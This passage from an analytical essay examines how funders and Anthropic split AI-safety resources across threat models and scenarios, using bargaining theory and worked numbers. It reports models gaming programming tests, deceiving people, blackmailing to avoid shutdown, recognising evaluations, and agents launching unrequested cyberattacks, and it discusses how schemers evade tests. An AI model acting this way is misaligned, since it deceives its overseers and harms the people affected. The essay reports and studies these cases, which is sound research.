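A funder can spread bets by backing several projects that would each help in a different future, or choose robust work, which helps in many futures at once. Suppose a robust project would do one unit of good per dollar whichever of the three threat models were right. Its expected value would be 1.00 per dollar, which beats the first dollar on A (0.50) or C (0.45) but not on B (1.40). If the return on B falls to half after $10 million, as in the earlier example, the robust project becomes the better choice once B has received $4 million. So a funder can justify robust work without being confident in any one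 threat model, but only if it is nearly as useful as more specialised work.

Coefficient Giving most explicitly discusses futures that differ in when powerful AI arrives. Most of its AI teams specialise by theme and hedge across different timelines, while one team, which Claire Zabel launched in 2025, works out what to do if transformative AI arrives within a few years. This protects against being wrong about dates, but not necessarily about how the catastrophe would happen, because a funder could prepare for deceptive AI in both 2028 and 2045 and still neglect model C.

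The technical safety team gave $157 million in 2025 through more than 200 grants, which averaged less than $800,000 each. Much of the increase over 2024 came from the 2025 request for proposals, for which the team changed its approval process to move faster. The request's 21 research areas covered a wide range of methods, but none addressed model C by name. A funder therefore had few ways to learn about C, despite having many ways to be right about A and B.

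In 2026 Coefficient Giving began making larger grants, and most of its grants above $20 million for catastrophic risks date from that year. The $160 million for Resolution, part of it conditional, is slightly more than the technical safety team gave to all its grantees in 2025. Coefficient Giving also granted more than $70 million to Redwood Research and $68 million to Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI, both over several years. That brings the total for the three organisations to nearly $300 million.

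These organisations do different work. Redwood studies deceptive systems and ways to control them, so its research is mostly relevant to B. Resolution concentrates on rigorous alignment research. Epoch collects data on AI and is adding programmes on the economics of AI, which could help under any of the three models, especially C. But a few large grants make the portfolio depend more on the judgement of a few teams. Coefficient Giving accepts some of that concentration because staff time is its main constraint, and it expects to keep refusing good proposals to prioritise its most important bets.

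### Whether the shares are arbitrary

Critics can object that the bucket shares are arbitrary and don't maximise anything. As with threat models, equal shares depend on how one counts the worldviews. Merging the two long-termist worldviews would have cut long-termist giving from half the money to a third. Weighting by credence avoids this problem because the merged worldview keeps the combined credence of both. But someone still has to choose the credences, decide how much the stakes should count, and settle on figures such as 10%.

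Coefficient Giving's explainer accepts much of this, acknowledging that the organisation has no precise formula and will fail to maximise impact "by any single standard". Coefficient Giving finds this acceptable because it sees no neutral way to choose the standard. Maximising human welfare would ignore animals, while maximising the welfare of all sentient beings would reject the view that human suffering is distinctively bad. It also cites diminishing returns as a reason to spread its money, but it would consider concentrating the money if it came to believe that one worldview was overwhelmingly better.

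A common scale wouldn't remove the need for judgement either. Coefficient Giving and GiveWell have similar aims in global health, and each has estimated the value of a sample of the other's grants. On Coefficient Giving's own grants, their estimates differed by a factor of 1.27 in 2022 and about 3 in 2025, when different researchers looked at different grants. Coefficient Giving gave both sides equal weight and changed its conversion rate. That change and a new estimate of how much of GiveWell's benefit comes through health made GiveWell's recommendations look 44% better. Researchers can find out that a conversion rate was wrong by studying more grants, but it is much less clear what evidence would show that the straightforward charity bucket should get 15% rather than 10%.

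This defence of the buckets is weaker for a split across AI threat models. Work on A, B and C mostly aims at the same result, a lower chance of catastrophe, so a funder can compare the options on one scale even if the estimates are poor. In 2018, Open Philanthropy similarly wanted separate buckets for disagreements about how much animals matter, but thought ordinary probabilities appropriate for the factual question of whether animals are conscious. A funder who reserves a third of an AI budget for each threat model therefore needs a different argument, such as diminishing returns. Model C is a partial exception, because disagreement about how bad it would be to live comfortably without any influence over the future is partly moral.

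## Whether to treat rival views as probabilities or as parties to a bargain

When Open Philanthropy planned its funding buckets in 2018, it hadn't decided how to treat the disagreement between worldviews. A funder can treat rival views as hypotheses, give each a probability and choose whatever does the most good on average. Or the funder can imagine a delegate for each view, give every delegate a share of the budget and let them make deals.

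The argument for bargaining has four steps:

1. Some worldviews disagree about what is valuable, and not only about the facts.
2. When they do, there may be no fact about how much a unit of good on one view is worth in the units of another.
3. Averaging across the views requires an exchange rate between their units, so whoever picks the rate decides the result.
4. Delegates judge each option only by their own standard, so they can agree on a budget without an exchange rate.

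Views are incommensurable when their measures of good can't be converted into a common unit. Coefficient Giving considers this the most compelling case for worldview diversification, while conceding that philosophers dispute it.

### How the unit can reverse the verdict

Open Philanthropy supported the third step by comparing people with chickens in two ways. In Method A, the unit is an improved human life, and an improved chicken life is worth some fraction of it. In Method B, the unit is an improved chicken life, and an improved human life is worth some number of them.

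Suppose a funder has 50% credence that a person counts as much as 100 chickens and 50% credence that a person counts as much as 10 million. If the funder measures value in people, a chicken is worth either 1% of a person or almost nothing. The average is about 0.5%, so a person is worth about 200 chickens. If the funder measures value in chickens, a person is worth either 100 chickens or 10 million, and the average is about 5 million. The funder's beliefs are the same in both cases, but the answers differ by a factor of about 25,000.

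The choice between methods A and B can change where the money goes. Under method A, as in the earlier example, a dollar for campaigns against cages does 2,500 times as much good as a dollar for health charities. Under method B, the health charities do ten times as much good per dollar as the campaigns. The ranking reverses because the largest number dominates an average, and each method assigns the large number to a different view. Open Philanthropy's 2018 update leaned towards method A, because more value is at stake in the world under the animal-inclusive view, but it offered no clear principle for choosing.

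One can accept the first three steps and still reject bargaining. A funder could rescale the views so that the gap between the best and worst options is the same size under each one, and then average as usual. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) treats this kind of rescaling as the main rival to its own bargaining model. Incommensurability is therefore a reason to distrust a simple average, but someone who prefers bargaining to rescaling needs a further reason, such as fairness.

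### Agreements behind a veil of ignorance

Karnofsky argues from fairness. He imagines people with different values negotiating behind a veil of ignorance, before they know how much money each will have. They might agree that anyone who ends up far richer than the others should put some money into each person's favourite cause, up to the point of diminishing returns.

His rule of thumb, that ten times the money does twice the good, shows why they would sign the agreement. Suppose only one of ten people will be rich, and the agreement has that person spend a tenth of the fortune on each person's cause. Each cause then gets half the good that the whole fortune would have done there. Without the agreement, each person has a one-in-ten chance of getting all of that good for their cause, or 10% of it on average. The agreement guarantees them 50%, which is five times as much.

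Nobody in this story compares one person's cause with another's, so the argument doesn't need a common unit. It does assume diminishing returns, though. If returns were constant, each person would be choosing between a one-in-ten chance of ten units and one unit for certain, and a risk-neutral person would have no preference.

The obvious objection is that no one actually made the agreement. Real donors already know how rich they are, and people aren't normally bound by promises they would have made in other circumstances. Karnofsky claims only that giving such agreements some weight is a good heuristic. The result also depends on who negotiates. If twenty people were behind the veil, each cause would get a twentieth of the fortune, so someone still has to decide which views are plausible enough to include.

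Open Philanthropy's example of the rare-disease treatment appeals to a different intuition, which it called the "outlier opportunities" principle. If the funder has $100 million, spending $1 million on the treatment would reduce what the animal delegate's campaigns could achieve by 1%. It would achieve ten times as much for the human delegate as spending the entire $100 million on ordinary health charities. If each delegate controlled even a small share of the budget, the human delegate would buy the treatment, but a funder who counts a chicken as 0.5% of a person would refuse.

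Someone who trusts the 0.5% figure can reply that refusing the treatment is correct, and that it looks irresistible only because nobody can picture a billion years of chicken life. The principle is also hard to apply. Open Philanthropy recognised that the first money spent in many causes might count as an outlier, because it pays for the staff who find the best grants.

### What the delegates would agree to

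The idea of imaginary delegates comes from Nick Bostrom's "Parliamentary Model" of moral uncertainty, which he called a kind of metaphor that was probably not exactly correct (Bostrom 2009). *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord 2021) develops the model in more detail. Each view gets delegates in proportion to its credence, and the delegates negotiate before they vote. Under majority rule, a view with 60% credence could win every vote, so Newberry and Ord prefer a lottery in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.

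Suppose a funder has 60% credence in a view that favours global health and 40% in a view that favours AI safety. If the delegates for the two views can't agree, health has a 60% chance of getting the whole budget and AI safety a 40% chance. If the good done grows with the square root of spending, both sides would rather split the money 60/40. The health delegates would then get 77% of the good that the whole budget could do for their cause, instead of 60% on average, and the AI safety delegates would get 63% instead of 40%.

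Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use a formula that the mathematician John Nash devised for bargaining between people. For each possible split, one takes each delegate's gain compared with having no agreement and raises it to the power of the view's credence. The best split is the one for which the product of these numbers is largest. Suppose supporters of the AI view claim that a dollar spent on AI safety does ten times as much good, if their view is right, as a dollar spent on health does if the health view is right. If having no agreement is worth zero to both delegates, they choose the health share h that maximises

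(√h)^0.6 × (10√(1 − h))^0.4.

The factor of 10 multiplies every split's score by about 2.5, so it can't change which split is best. Health gets 60% and AI gets 40%, however high the claimed stakes. An expected-value calculation instead adds the two sides, maximising 0.6 × √h + 0.4 × 10 × √(1 − h), and gives AI about 98%.

| Rule, with square-root returns | AI's share if supporters claim equal stakes | Ten times the stakes | 100 times the stakes |
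|---|---|---|---|
| Fund only the most probable view | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Expected value | 31% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| Expected value after rescaling both views to the same range | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| Nash bargaining | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Nash bargaining also avoids the counting problem that affects equal buckets. If someone splits the AI view into two identical views with 20% credence each, each gets 20% of the money, and the total for AI doesn't change. If a funder backs only the most probable view, however, the choice can depend on how finely the views are divided. Newberry and Ord imagine someone with 90% credence in utilitarianism, spread evenly over ten variants, and 10% credence in egoism. Egoism is then the most probable single view, so this person would have to follow it despite being 90% sure it is false.

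The 60/40 result depends on what happens if the delegates fail to agree. If a quarter of the budget would then go to health and the rest would stay unspent, the health delegate would have less to lose by walking away, and the formula would raise health's share to 78%. The delegates are imaginary, so we can't investigate what would happen without a deal, as we could try to do with real negotiators. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest choosing whichever no-deal outcome makes the theory give sensible answers.

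In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* (Happier Lives Institute, 2022), Harry Lloyd proposes that each moral view's delegate own a share of the money equal to the credence in that view, to spend or trade. Lloyd objects that Nash bargaining penalises a view for being averse to risk. In his example, a view with 60% credence gets only half the money because its delegate would accept a smaller share to avoid a lottery. Under his own theory, the split is 60/40 unless the delegates find a trade that both prefer.

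In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) also explores a bargain in which delegates start with money in proportion to the credence in their views. This comes closest to Open Philanthropy's buckets and is simpler than Nash's formula. But the approach assumes proportional shares, so it can't explain why 60% credence should give a view 60% of the money.

### Protection from inflated claims, or blindness to real stakes

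Ignoring the claimed stakes protects a funder from fanaticism, where a tiny credence in an enormous payoff decides everything. Under the expected-value rule with square-root returns, a view with 1% credence gets 90% of the budget if its supporters claim about 300 times the stakes of the other view. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a woman who is almost sure that insects can't suffer but devotes nearly all her time and money to them because there are about 10 billion billion of them. Under Nash bargaining with a starting point of zero, insects would get a share of her resources about equal to her tiny credence that they can suffer. But some starting points still let a view with very low credence decide the outcome.

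Others think ignoring stakes is a defect. Suppose someone is 60% sure that eating meat is fine and 40% sure that it is as bad as cannibalism, and only slightly prefers the taste of meat. It seems reasonable for this person to give up meat, because so much more is at stake if eating meat is wrong.

The two kinds of mistake reduce expected good by different amounts. If a dollar for AI safety would do ten times as much good, the 60/40 split does 26% less expected good than the best split. If the stakes are equal, a funder who believed the tenfold claim and gave AI 98% does 33% less expected good than the best split, while the 60/40 split does less than 1% worse.

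A funder who merely distrusts the claim can discount it, which is simpler than bargaining. If there is a 20% chance that the tenfold figure is right and an 80% chance that the stakes are equal, the average is 2.8 times the stakes, and AI should get 78%. Suspicion of inflated claims is therefore a weak argument for bargaining. The stronger argument is that the two views have no common unit. Without one, "ten times the stakes" has no meaning across them and can't be true or false, so discounting it makes no sense.

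Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded in 2019 that bargaining was worse than at least one version of the expected-value approach. One of their reasons was that, if returns are constant, Nash bargaining ranks a 60/40 split of a donation no higher than a weighted coin toss for the whole sum. Few people who feel drawn to splitting would accept that the two are equally good. This objection has less force for a large funder, which faces diminishing returns, because both delegates then prefer the split. In the published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), they considered it an open question which approach was better.

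Their other objection is that the result depends on how many decisions the delegates settle at once. A donor might give equal weight to two moral theories and face two unrelated choices. Each theory says one choice matters 19 times as much as the other, but they disagree about which. If the delegates settle the choices separately, a fair coin toss decides each one, and both delegates score 0 on average on a scale from −10 to 10. If they settle the choices together, each gives way on the choice that matters less to them, and both score 9. A funder would also get different results from bargaining over one year's budget than from bargaining over ten years' budgets together, and no period is obviously the right one.

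### A loan between two worldviews

Delegates who negotiate several years' budgets together can lend to each other. Suppose an AI delegate and a health delegate each control $50 million now and another $50 million in five years. The AI delegate expects advanced AI soon and thinks money spent now will do three times as much good as the same amount spent later. The health delegate thinks money will do equal good in either period. For both, the good done within each period grows with the square root of the amount spent.

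The AI delegate borrows $20 million now and repays $30 million in five years.

| | Spends now | Spends in five years | Good done without the loan | Good done with the loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $70m | $20m | 28.3 | 29.6 |
| Health | $30m | $80m | 14.1 | 14.4 |

Each delegate measures the good in their own units, so the rows can't be added or compared. But both delegates gain by their own standard, even though the funder has no extra money. Any repayment between about $25 million and $40 million would leave both better off, and bargaining theories differ on where in that range it should fall.

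The gains are small, so the loan is worthwhile only if repayment is likely. If a default by the AI delegate would leave the health delegate with only the original $50 million to spend in the second period, the health delegate should lend only if the chance of repayment is above 85%.

Repayment is hard to guarantee inside one organisation. The delegates are imaginary, so the same leaders decide whether to borrow and whether to repay, and nobody can sue them for changing their minds. They are also likely to change their minds when the loan falls due. If AI has advanced quickly, the AI staff will point to urgent new work and argue that repaying now would be reckless. If it hasn't, the organisation may have lost confidence in the AI view and cut its budget, leaving little to repay with. A donor could make repayment more likely by putting the money in a separate account or giving an outside board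 control of it, but this would also stop the donor from responding to new evidence.

Lloyd thinks a funder who has largely given up a view shouldn't still be bound by that view's old contracts. Otherwise, he says, the funder is governed by the "dead hand" of past credences. He objects to contracts based on outdated evidence for the same reason. In one of his examples, a delegate makes concessions now in exchange for protection in case 100 more units of money arrive later, which has a 20% chance of happening. The contract allocates about 75 of those units to the delegate's preferred option. If the money arrives, Lloyd would replace the contract with the one the delegates would have signed had they known it was coming, and the preferred option would get only 55. This keeps the funder's decisions up to date, but it makes the protection worth less when the delegate needs it. A health delegate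 who knew the funder would rewrite contracts this way should charge more for a loan or refuse to lend.

Open Philanthropy considered a related deal in 2018. Long-termist buckets would get more money if the risk of permanent civilisational collapse within 100 years looked higher than one threshold, and near-termist buckets would get more if it looked lower than another. The deal would need a trusted estimate of the risk, and the staff best placed to produce one would probably work for the long-termist buckets.

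Deals that the delegates complete at once avoid most of these problems. Suppose each controls $50 million and would otherwise spend it on a project the other considers useless. With constant returns, both gain by pooling their money in a third project if each thinks it is more than half as good as their own favourite. Pandemic preparedness might qualify, since it could protect people now and reduce the chance of a global catastrophe. But few projects are likely to score that highly by such different standards.

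### What remains of the argument for AI threat models

Most disagreements about AI threat models are factual, so the argument for bargaining mostly fails at its first step. Work on visible errors from flawed training goals (model A) and work on deliberate deception (model B) can both be measured by how much they lower the probability of a catastrophe.

Lloyd defends proportional splitting only for moral uncertainty. He thinks dividing money in proportion to factual probabilities is usually a mistake. He cites research on investors who spread their savings evenly across whatever funds a provider offers. Many put four fifths of their money in bonds when offered four bond funds and one stock fund, while similar investors put four fifths in stocks when the numbers were reversed. A funder who gives each AI threat model a share equal to the funder's credence in it at least has a reason for the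 proportions, but is still ignoring how much good the money would do.

In the three-model example, a split by credence would give $50 million to model A, $35 million to B and $15 million to gradual loss of influence (C). With square-root returns and the funder's own estimates, this split does 13.6 units of good, which is less than the best split (15.5) and slightly less than giving everything to B (14.0).

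Disputes over method are the strongest reason to keep some bargaining. Open Philanthropy worried in 2018 that some people reject speculative estimates altogether, and that answering their objection with another speculative estimate would beg the question. AI safety has similar disputes. A researcher who trusts only experiments may give no weight to the claim that work on B is four times as valuable as work on A, because nobody has measured it. A theorist may think that experiments on today's systems reveal little about much more capable ones, and so may be unmoved by a long run of experimental successes. Averaging their estimates requires someone to decide how much each kind of evidence counts, which is what the researchers disagree about.

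But methods, unlike moral values, have track records. If theorists predict a form of deception that experimenters later find, the experimenters have reason to trust the theory more. Good researchers can change their minds in this way, whereas Lloyd's model assumes each delegate is certain their own theory is true. Bargaining would therefore preserve a disagreement that more research might settle.

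Bargaining also needs credences, because the parliament, Nash's formula and Lloyd's property rights all use them to decide how much power each delegate has. A funder who doubts that work on B is four times as valuable could bargain to avoid relying on that number. Bargaining doesn't help a funder who doubts the 35% credence in B, because that credence determines B's share.

A funder who takes the dispute over method seriously could set aside some money for theory and let theorists judge the proposals, since an experimental benchmark might miss their merits. This would protect against relying on the wrong kind of evidence. The theorists would still have to divide their share among the threat models, but they could use credences and estimates of value for that, as usual.

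## Anthropic's plan for optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios

An AI company choosing between safety projects faces the same problem as a funder, except that it also builds the systems that could do the harm. Anthropic published its plan in March 2023 in *Core views on AI safety*. The plan describes what the company would do in three scenarios, which differ in how hard it is to build advanced AI that poses little risk to people. Anthropic didn't divide its research by moral worldview or threat model.

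In optimistic scenarios, safety failures are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe because the techniques of 2023 are already largely good enough. One of these is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce answers people prefer. Another is Constitutional AI, in which a model learns from an AI's feedback, which is based on written principles. The main remaining dangers would be misuse, widespread automation and shifts in international power. Anthropic would then help people benefit from AI sooner, and might put more of its effort into advising policymakers.

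In intermediate scenarios, advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, but enough scientific and engineering work would prevent it. Anthropic's job would be to find safe methods for training powerful systems and get others to use those methods.

In pessimistic scenarios, nobody can control a system that is broadly more intelligent than people, or choose its values, so nobody should build one. Anthropic would collect evidence that safety techniques can't prevent a catastrophe and "sound the alarm" so that governments and other institutions could act. If it were barely possible to make such a system safe, Anthropic might instead support halting AI progress while researchers worked on safety.

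The research was meant to produce better techniques for making AI safe and better ways to test how safe a system is. Both are useful in every scenario. The techniques make systems safe if that is achievable, and the tests confirm it. If safety isn't achievable, the techniques' failure is evidence of that, and the tests help convince other people. According to Anthropic's *Alignment* page, its alignment team still divides its work similarly, into alignment training and "evaluation and oversight".

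### Matching the research to the scenarios

Anthropic listed six research directions. Chris Olah, a co-founder who works on interpretability, explained in comments under the post which scenarios most of them were for.

| Research direction | What researchers do | Where it helps most |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic interpretability | Work out what a neural network is computing | Pessimistic and harder intermediate scenarios |
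| Scalable oversight | Use AI to help people supervise work they can't fully check | Intermediate scenarios |
| Process-oriented learning | Reward a system for steps that people understand, not for results | Intermediate scenarios |
| Understanding generalisation | Trace a model's behaviour back to its training data | Pessimistic scenarios, among others |
| Testing for dangerous failure modes | Train traits such as deception into small models to study them safely | Many scenarios, especially pessimistic ones |
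| Societal impacts and evaluations | Measure how AI systems could affect society | Optimistic scenarios |

The last match is an inference from the risks that would remain if safety were easy.

Anthropic hoped that scalable oversight and process-oriented learning would produce models that pass even very hard tests, but a competent schemer would pass them too. Anthropic called interpretability a "big, risky bet", but thought it would make telling a schemer from a safe model "merely very difficult", when other methods would make it nearly impossible.

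Suppose a company gives each scenario a credence of one third. It expects a model to pass its tests with 90% probability in the optimistic scenario, 50% in the intermediate one, and 90% in the pessimistic one, where the model is hiding its aims. If the model passes, the company should raise its credence in the pessimistic scenario from 33% to 39%. Passing is evidence against the intermediate scenario, but it doesn't help distinguish the optimistic scenario from the pessimistic one.

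Suppose researchers can also look inside the model, using a method that detects hidden aims 80% of the time and raises a false alarm 5% of the time. Credence in the pessimistic scenario falls to 12% if they find nothing and rises to 91% if the method raises an alarm. A company could therefore reasonably pay for interpretability research even if it would probably fail. The method has to be good, though, because if it detected hidden aims only 20% of the time, finding nothing would leave the credence at 35%.

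### Where the effort went first

Anthropic's post gave no probabilities for the scenarios, and a reader asked for them in the comments. Olah didn't want to give an official distribution, but thought his colleagues' views averaged out to roughly a uniform prior, which spreads credence evenly over the possibilities. There were plausible arguments for many views and almost no evidence to choose between them. He added that a one-third chance of the pessimistic scenario would be "absolutely terrifying".

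Olah said Anthropic was more invested in optimistic scenarios at the time, mainly because progress there was easiest. He gave the example of work that might raise the chance of things going well from 20% to 30%. Simple techniques also give researchers something to build on and to compare later methods with. In many pessimistic scenarios, easy techniques seem to work and then fail, so researchers need those techniques before they can study the failures.

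Olah probably meant the post's "medium-easy" scenarios when he wrote about "relatively optimistic" worlds. In those scenarios, developers can make a lot of progress by improving methods like Constitutional AI. He also used the same argument to defend working on scenarios of medium difficulty. His answer would otherwise seem to conflict with the post, which said that research was most likely to make a large difference in intermediate scenarios. The chance of success also can't start at 20% in what the post calls an optimistic scenario, because catastrophe is unlikely there whatever Anthropic does.

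This is the marginal-return reasoning from the three-model example, which also implies moving to harder problems as the easy gains run out. Olah expected the number of projects aimed at pessimistic scenarios to grow.

### When one scenario's remedy is another's danger

A commenter in the same thread objected that the parts of Anthropic's plan conflict. If safety is fairly easy, training larger models does little harm and may help. If safety is nearly impossible, or if deception appears suddenly as models grow, training larger models could cause a catastrophe. In that case, a company that does both safety research and frontier training isn't hedged, because the research doesn't undo the harm.

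The following values, which are invented, show the problem.

| Action | Optimistic | Intermediate | Pessimistic | Average at equal credences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research on existing models | +2 | +3 | +1 | +2 |
| Training a larger model | +3 | +2 | −20 | −5 |
| Both | +5 | +5 | −19 | −3 |

The company can fund the research without knowing which scenario it is in, because the research does some good in all of them. Training a larger model is worthwhile only if the company gives the pessimistic scenario less than about an 11% chance, assuming it splits the remaining probability equally between the other two.

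Training could also be worthwhile if the company recognised a pessimistic scenario and stopped before doing any harm. With a one-third credence in that scenario, it would need to do both more than 75% of the time. If it had a 90% chance of recognising the danger and an 80% chance of then stopping, it would do both only 72% of the time. So the case for training frontier models depends on how good the company's tests are and whether it would stop.

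The commenter also complained that a uniform prior leaves enough "wiggle room" to justify scaling whatever anyone argues. If a critic says that larger models are dangerous, the company can appeal to the optimistic scenario, and if the critic insists on the pessimistic scenario, the company can answer that it needs larger models to produce the evidence for its alarm. This is a fair complaint about the plan, but the wiggle room comes from the company not saying how much harm it thinks it might do, or what result would make it stop. The uniform prior isn't the cause, since equal credences in the table count against training the larger model.

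Anthropic had several reasons for working at the frontier. Some of the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models. These include Constitutional AI and debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge the answer. Researchers also need to see whether their methods still work as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on large models are likely to prove it. Anthropic acknowledged that such work could speed up the arrival of dangerous technology. It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, but used it for safety research and did not deploy it until the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

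These are good reasons for safety researchers to have access to frontier models, but they don't show that a safety-minded company should keep training larger ones. The commenter thought researchers had almost no idea why abilities appear when they do, and wanted Anthropic to stop scaling and work out how new ones had appeared between GPT-3 and GPT-4. As an example of a jump in ability, the commenter cited an Anthropic paper that discussed OpenAI's GPT-3 results. A version of GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) got about 8% of three-digit additions right, while the version with 175 billion got 80%.

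Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still thinks slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he compares studying the alignment of those early models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. A reader who returned to the thread in 2026 saw a missed opportunity, because the abilities that models gain now are much harder to define and measure than arithmetic. Both could be right, since the models of 2023 may have been too weak for researchers to learn much about deception but simple enough for them to learn how abilities emerge.

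Anthropic can also argue that a rival would train the larger model anyway. If so, Anthropic adds less harm in a pessimistic scenario but also less good in the others, so the argument works only if Anthropic trains the model more safily or makes its rivals more careful. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, claims that it does make them more careful. He says that when new employees tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies soon take more interest in it. He calls this a "Race to the Top", and admits that it works best for the leading company, whose lead also speeds up the whole field.

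### Research that isn't always harmless

The line between harmless research and risky action is less clear than the table suggests. RLHF made models both safer and more valuable as products, so people still argue about whether it counts as safety research, though Anthropic thinks it does. Even interpretability research can speed up AI progress. Another commenter pointed out that a Stanford lab credited it with helping to inspire Hyena, a neural network design that takes much less computation to train. Olah replied that Anthropic treats no area of research as automatically safe to publish. It weighs the safety benefit of each release against the risk of speeding up AI progress, and formally reviews difficult cases.

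Safety research also uses computing power that could serve other purposes. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that, in the baseline, devotes 50% of its computing power to capabilities research, 5% to safety research and 45% to paying customers. Moving computing power from customers to safety, especially early on, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in a dangerous version of the model and from 25% to 14% in a milder one. Customers lose 11.5% of the services they would otherwise have received during the period of fastest progress.

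The same policy therefore helps at two different levels of danger. Gan also finds that a company loses little by settling its allocation before it knows how well safety research works, unless that research also advances capabilities. But the percentages follow from assumptions about risk and aren't forecasts. The model assumes that safety research makes AI less dangerous, so it doesn't cover a fully pessimistic scenario, in which no amount of research would be enough.

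### What Anthropic's researchers have concluded since

Anthropic doesn't appear to have published odds for the three scenarios since 2023, but some of its senior researchers have given their own views. The most detailed come from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, and his colleague Jan Leike.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) uses Olah's scale of how difficult alignment could be. It runs from trivial, through building a steam engine and the Apollo Moon landing, to P versus NP, an unsolved problem in computer science. Hubinger considers most current models pretty well aligned, but he sees little evidence against the Apollo level of difficulty, which corresponds roughly to a hard intermediate scenario. He is somewhat sceptical that alignment is as hard as P versus NP.

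Hubinger's reason is that researchers haven't yet encountered the problems they expected to be hardest. People can still read and check what current models do. The misaligned models found so far were easy to catch, often because they wrote out their bad intentions in their reasoning. In early 2024 he estimated separately how likely each of three sources of misalignment was to be catastrophic.

| Source of misalignment | Hubinger's estimate in early 2024 | What he thought in November 2025 |
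|---|---|---|
| Training a model to predict text | 5–10% | Now 1–5%, because larger models still haven't become agents with their own goals |
| Further training that brings out a misaligned character | 10–15% | Seen in practice, but only in forms that are easy to detect |
| Training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business | 20–25% | Still the most worrying, and barely tested |

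He revised only one estimate, which was already the lowest. He worried most about training on long tasks because it rewards a system for gaining money and influence, and companies had done little of it by then. The good results of the previous two years are therefore little evidence about the danger he thought most likely.

In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) says he is more hopeful than he has ever been. Early in 2025 he was worried enough to write an internal memo. Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to cheat on programming tests, and early versions of Claude Opus 4 deceived people at record rates. By November, Opus 4.5 did much better in automated audits, in which one AI system tries to provoke bad behaviour and another judges the result. Fairly simple changes to training had reduced one group of faults, including blackmailing people to avoid being shut down, to almost zero.

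A deceptive model might also do well in such an audit if it recognised the test. Leike's team found and removed a set of training data that made Opus 4.5 much more likely to notice that it was being tested. The final model noticed tests less often and behaved better. If its good behaviour had depended on recognising tests, it should have behaved worse, so this is some evidence against the worst case. The team also used methods that look inside the model to estimate how much awareness of being tested affected its behaviour, which is the kind of use Anthropic hoped for when it bet on interpretability.

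Leike still describes current work as alignment "on easy mode", because people can understand what the models produce. He wants to build an AI researcher that is about as good as people at alignment research and trustworthy enough to solve the harder problem of aligning a superintelligence, which he doesn't expect to do directly. Hubinger supports this plan but thinks people must work on the hard problems too, partly because the automated researcher may arrive too late or need some of the same problems solved before anyone can trust it. They agree that the hardest part is unsolved, and differ mainly in how much confidence they take from progress on the easier part.

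The company's official assessments concern the models it already has. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, claims that these models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Its stated limitations include the possibilities that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes and that dangerous abilities or tendencies change suddenly with scale. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), METR, an independent evaluator, questioned the report's methods but agreed that the risk was low.

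The report raised Anthropic's rating of the catastrophic risk from known misalignment from "very low" to "low", as unwire.hk's *Anthropic警告 知識工作失業率近兩成 主管稱AI 有可能滅絕全人類* (2026) noted. In September, Hubinger said that he personally put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%, and that Anthropic had no clear plan for aligning superintelligence. The low rating is compatible with his statements because he was worried about future systems that improve themselves. A low rating today therefore can't settle which scenario is right, since the risk from today's models could be low in all three.

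### The promise to sound the alarm

In September 2026, Amodei called on the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities. He worried that AI systems were doing more and more of the work of building their successors. He also cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, including one on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

Amodei's alarm differs from the one Anthropic described in 2023, which was meant for a world where safety techniques can't work. He wants to give those techniques time to work, and believes that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, he thinks companies should put more resources into careful operations, alignment, interpretability and testing. Extra time for this work is most valuable in an intermediate scenario.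 In an optimistic one, it mainly delays the benefits of AI, and in a pessimistic one, it postpones the catastrophe without preventing it. So although Anthropic hasn't published new odds, Amodei's proposal suggests that he is betting on an intermediate scenario.

In his November essay, Amodei says he believes that AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He also considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, because AI has great benefits and authoritarian states might build it first. In 2023, Anthropic had said it should always act as though it might be in a pessimistic scenario until it had enough evidence that it wasn't. Under Amodei's rule, the company would stop only after evidence showed that safety was impossible. The difference matters because, as Anthropic warned in 2023, the worst scenarios may look like the best ones until very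 powerful systems exist.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, Amodei (2026) called the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling. Anthropic's pessimistic scenario, in which advanced AI can't be made safe, doesn't make doom inevitable, because people could respond by not building it.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei has to assume the problem is manageable, because only someone who believes care and competence are enough could justify racing to superintelligence to set a good example. If Anthropic's best practices are still far from adequate, persuading rivals to copy them does too little good to justify speeding up the race.

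A promise to stop also helps less if the company has only a small lead over its rivals. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, believes that Anthropic is really racing to build the most capable AI it can control, after which it would pause and spend its lead on alignment research. CA23 accepts that this might be the best strategy if the risk of misalignment is negligible, but expects the lead to be less than a month. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. If CA23's estimate is right, Anthropic couldn't get that much time unless its rivals slowed down too.

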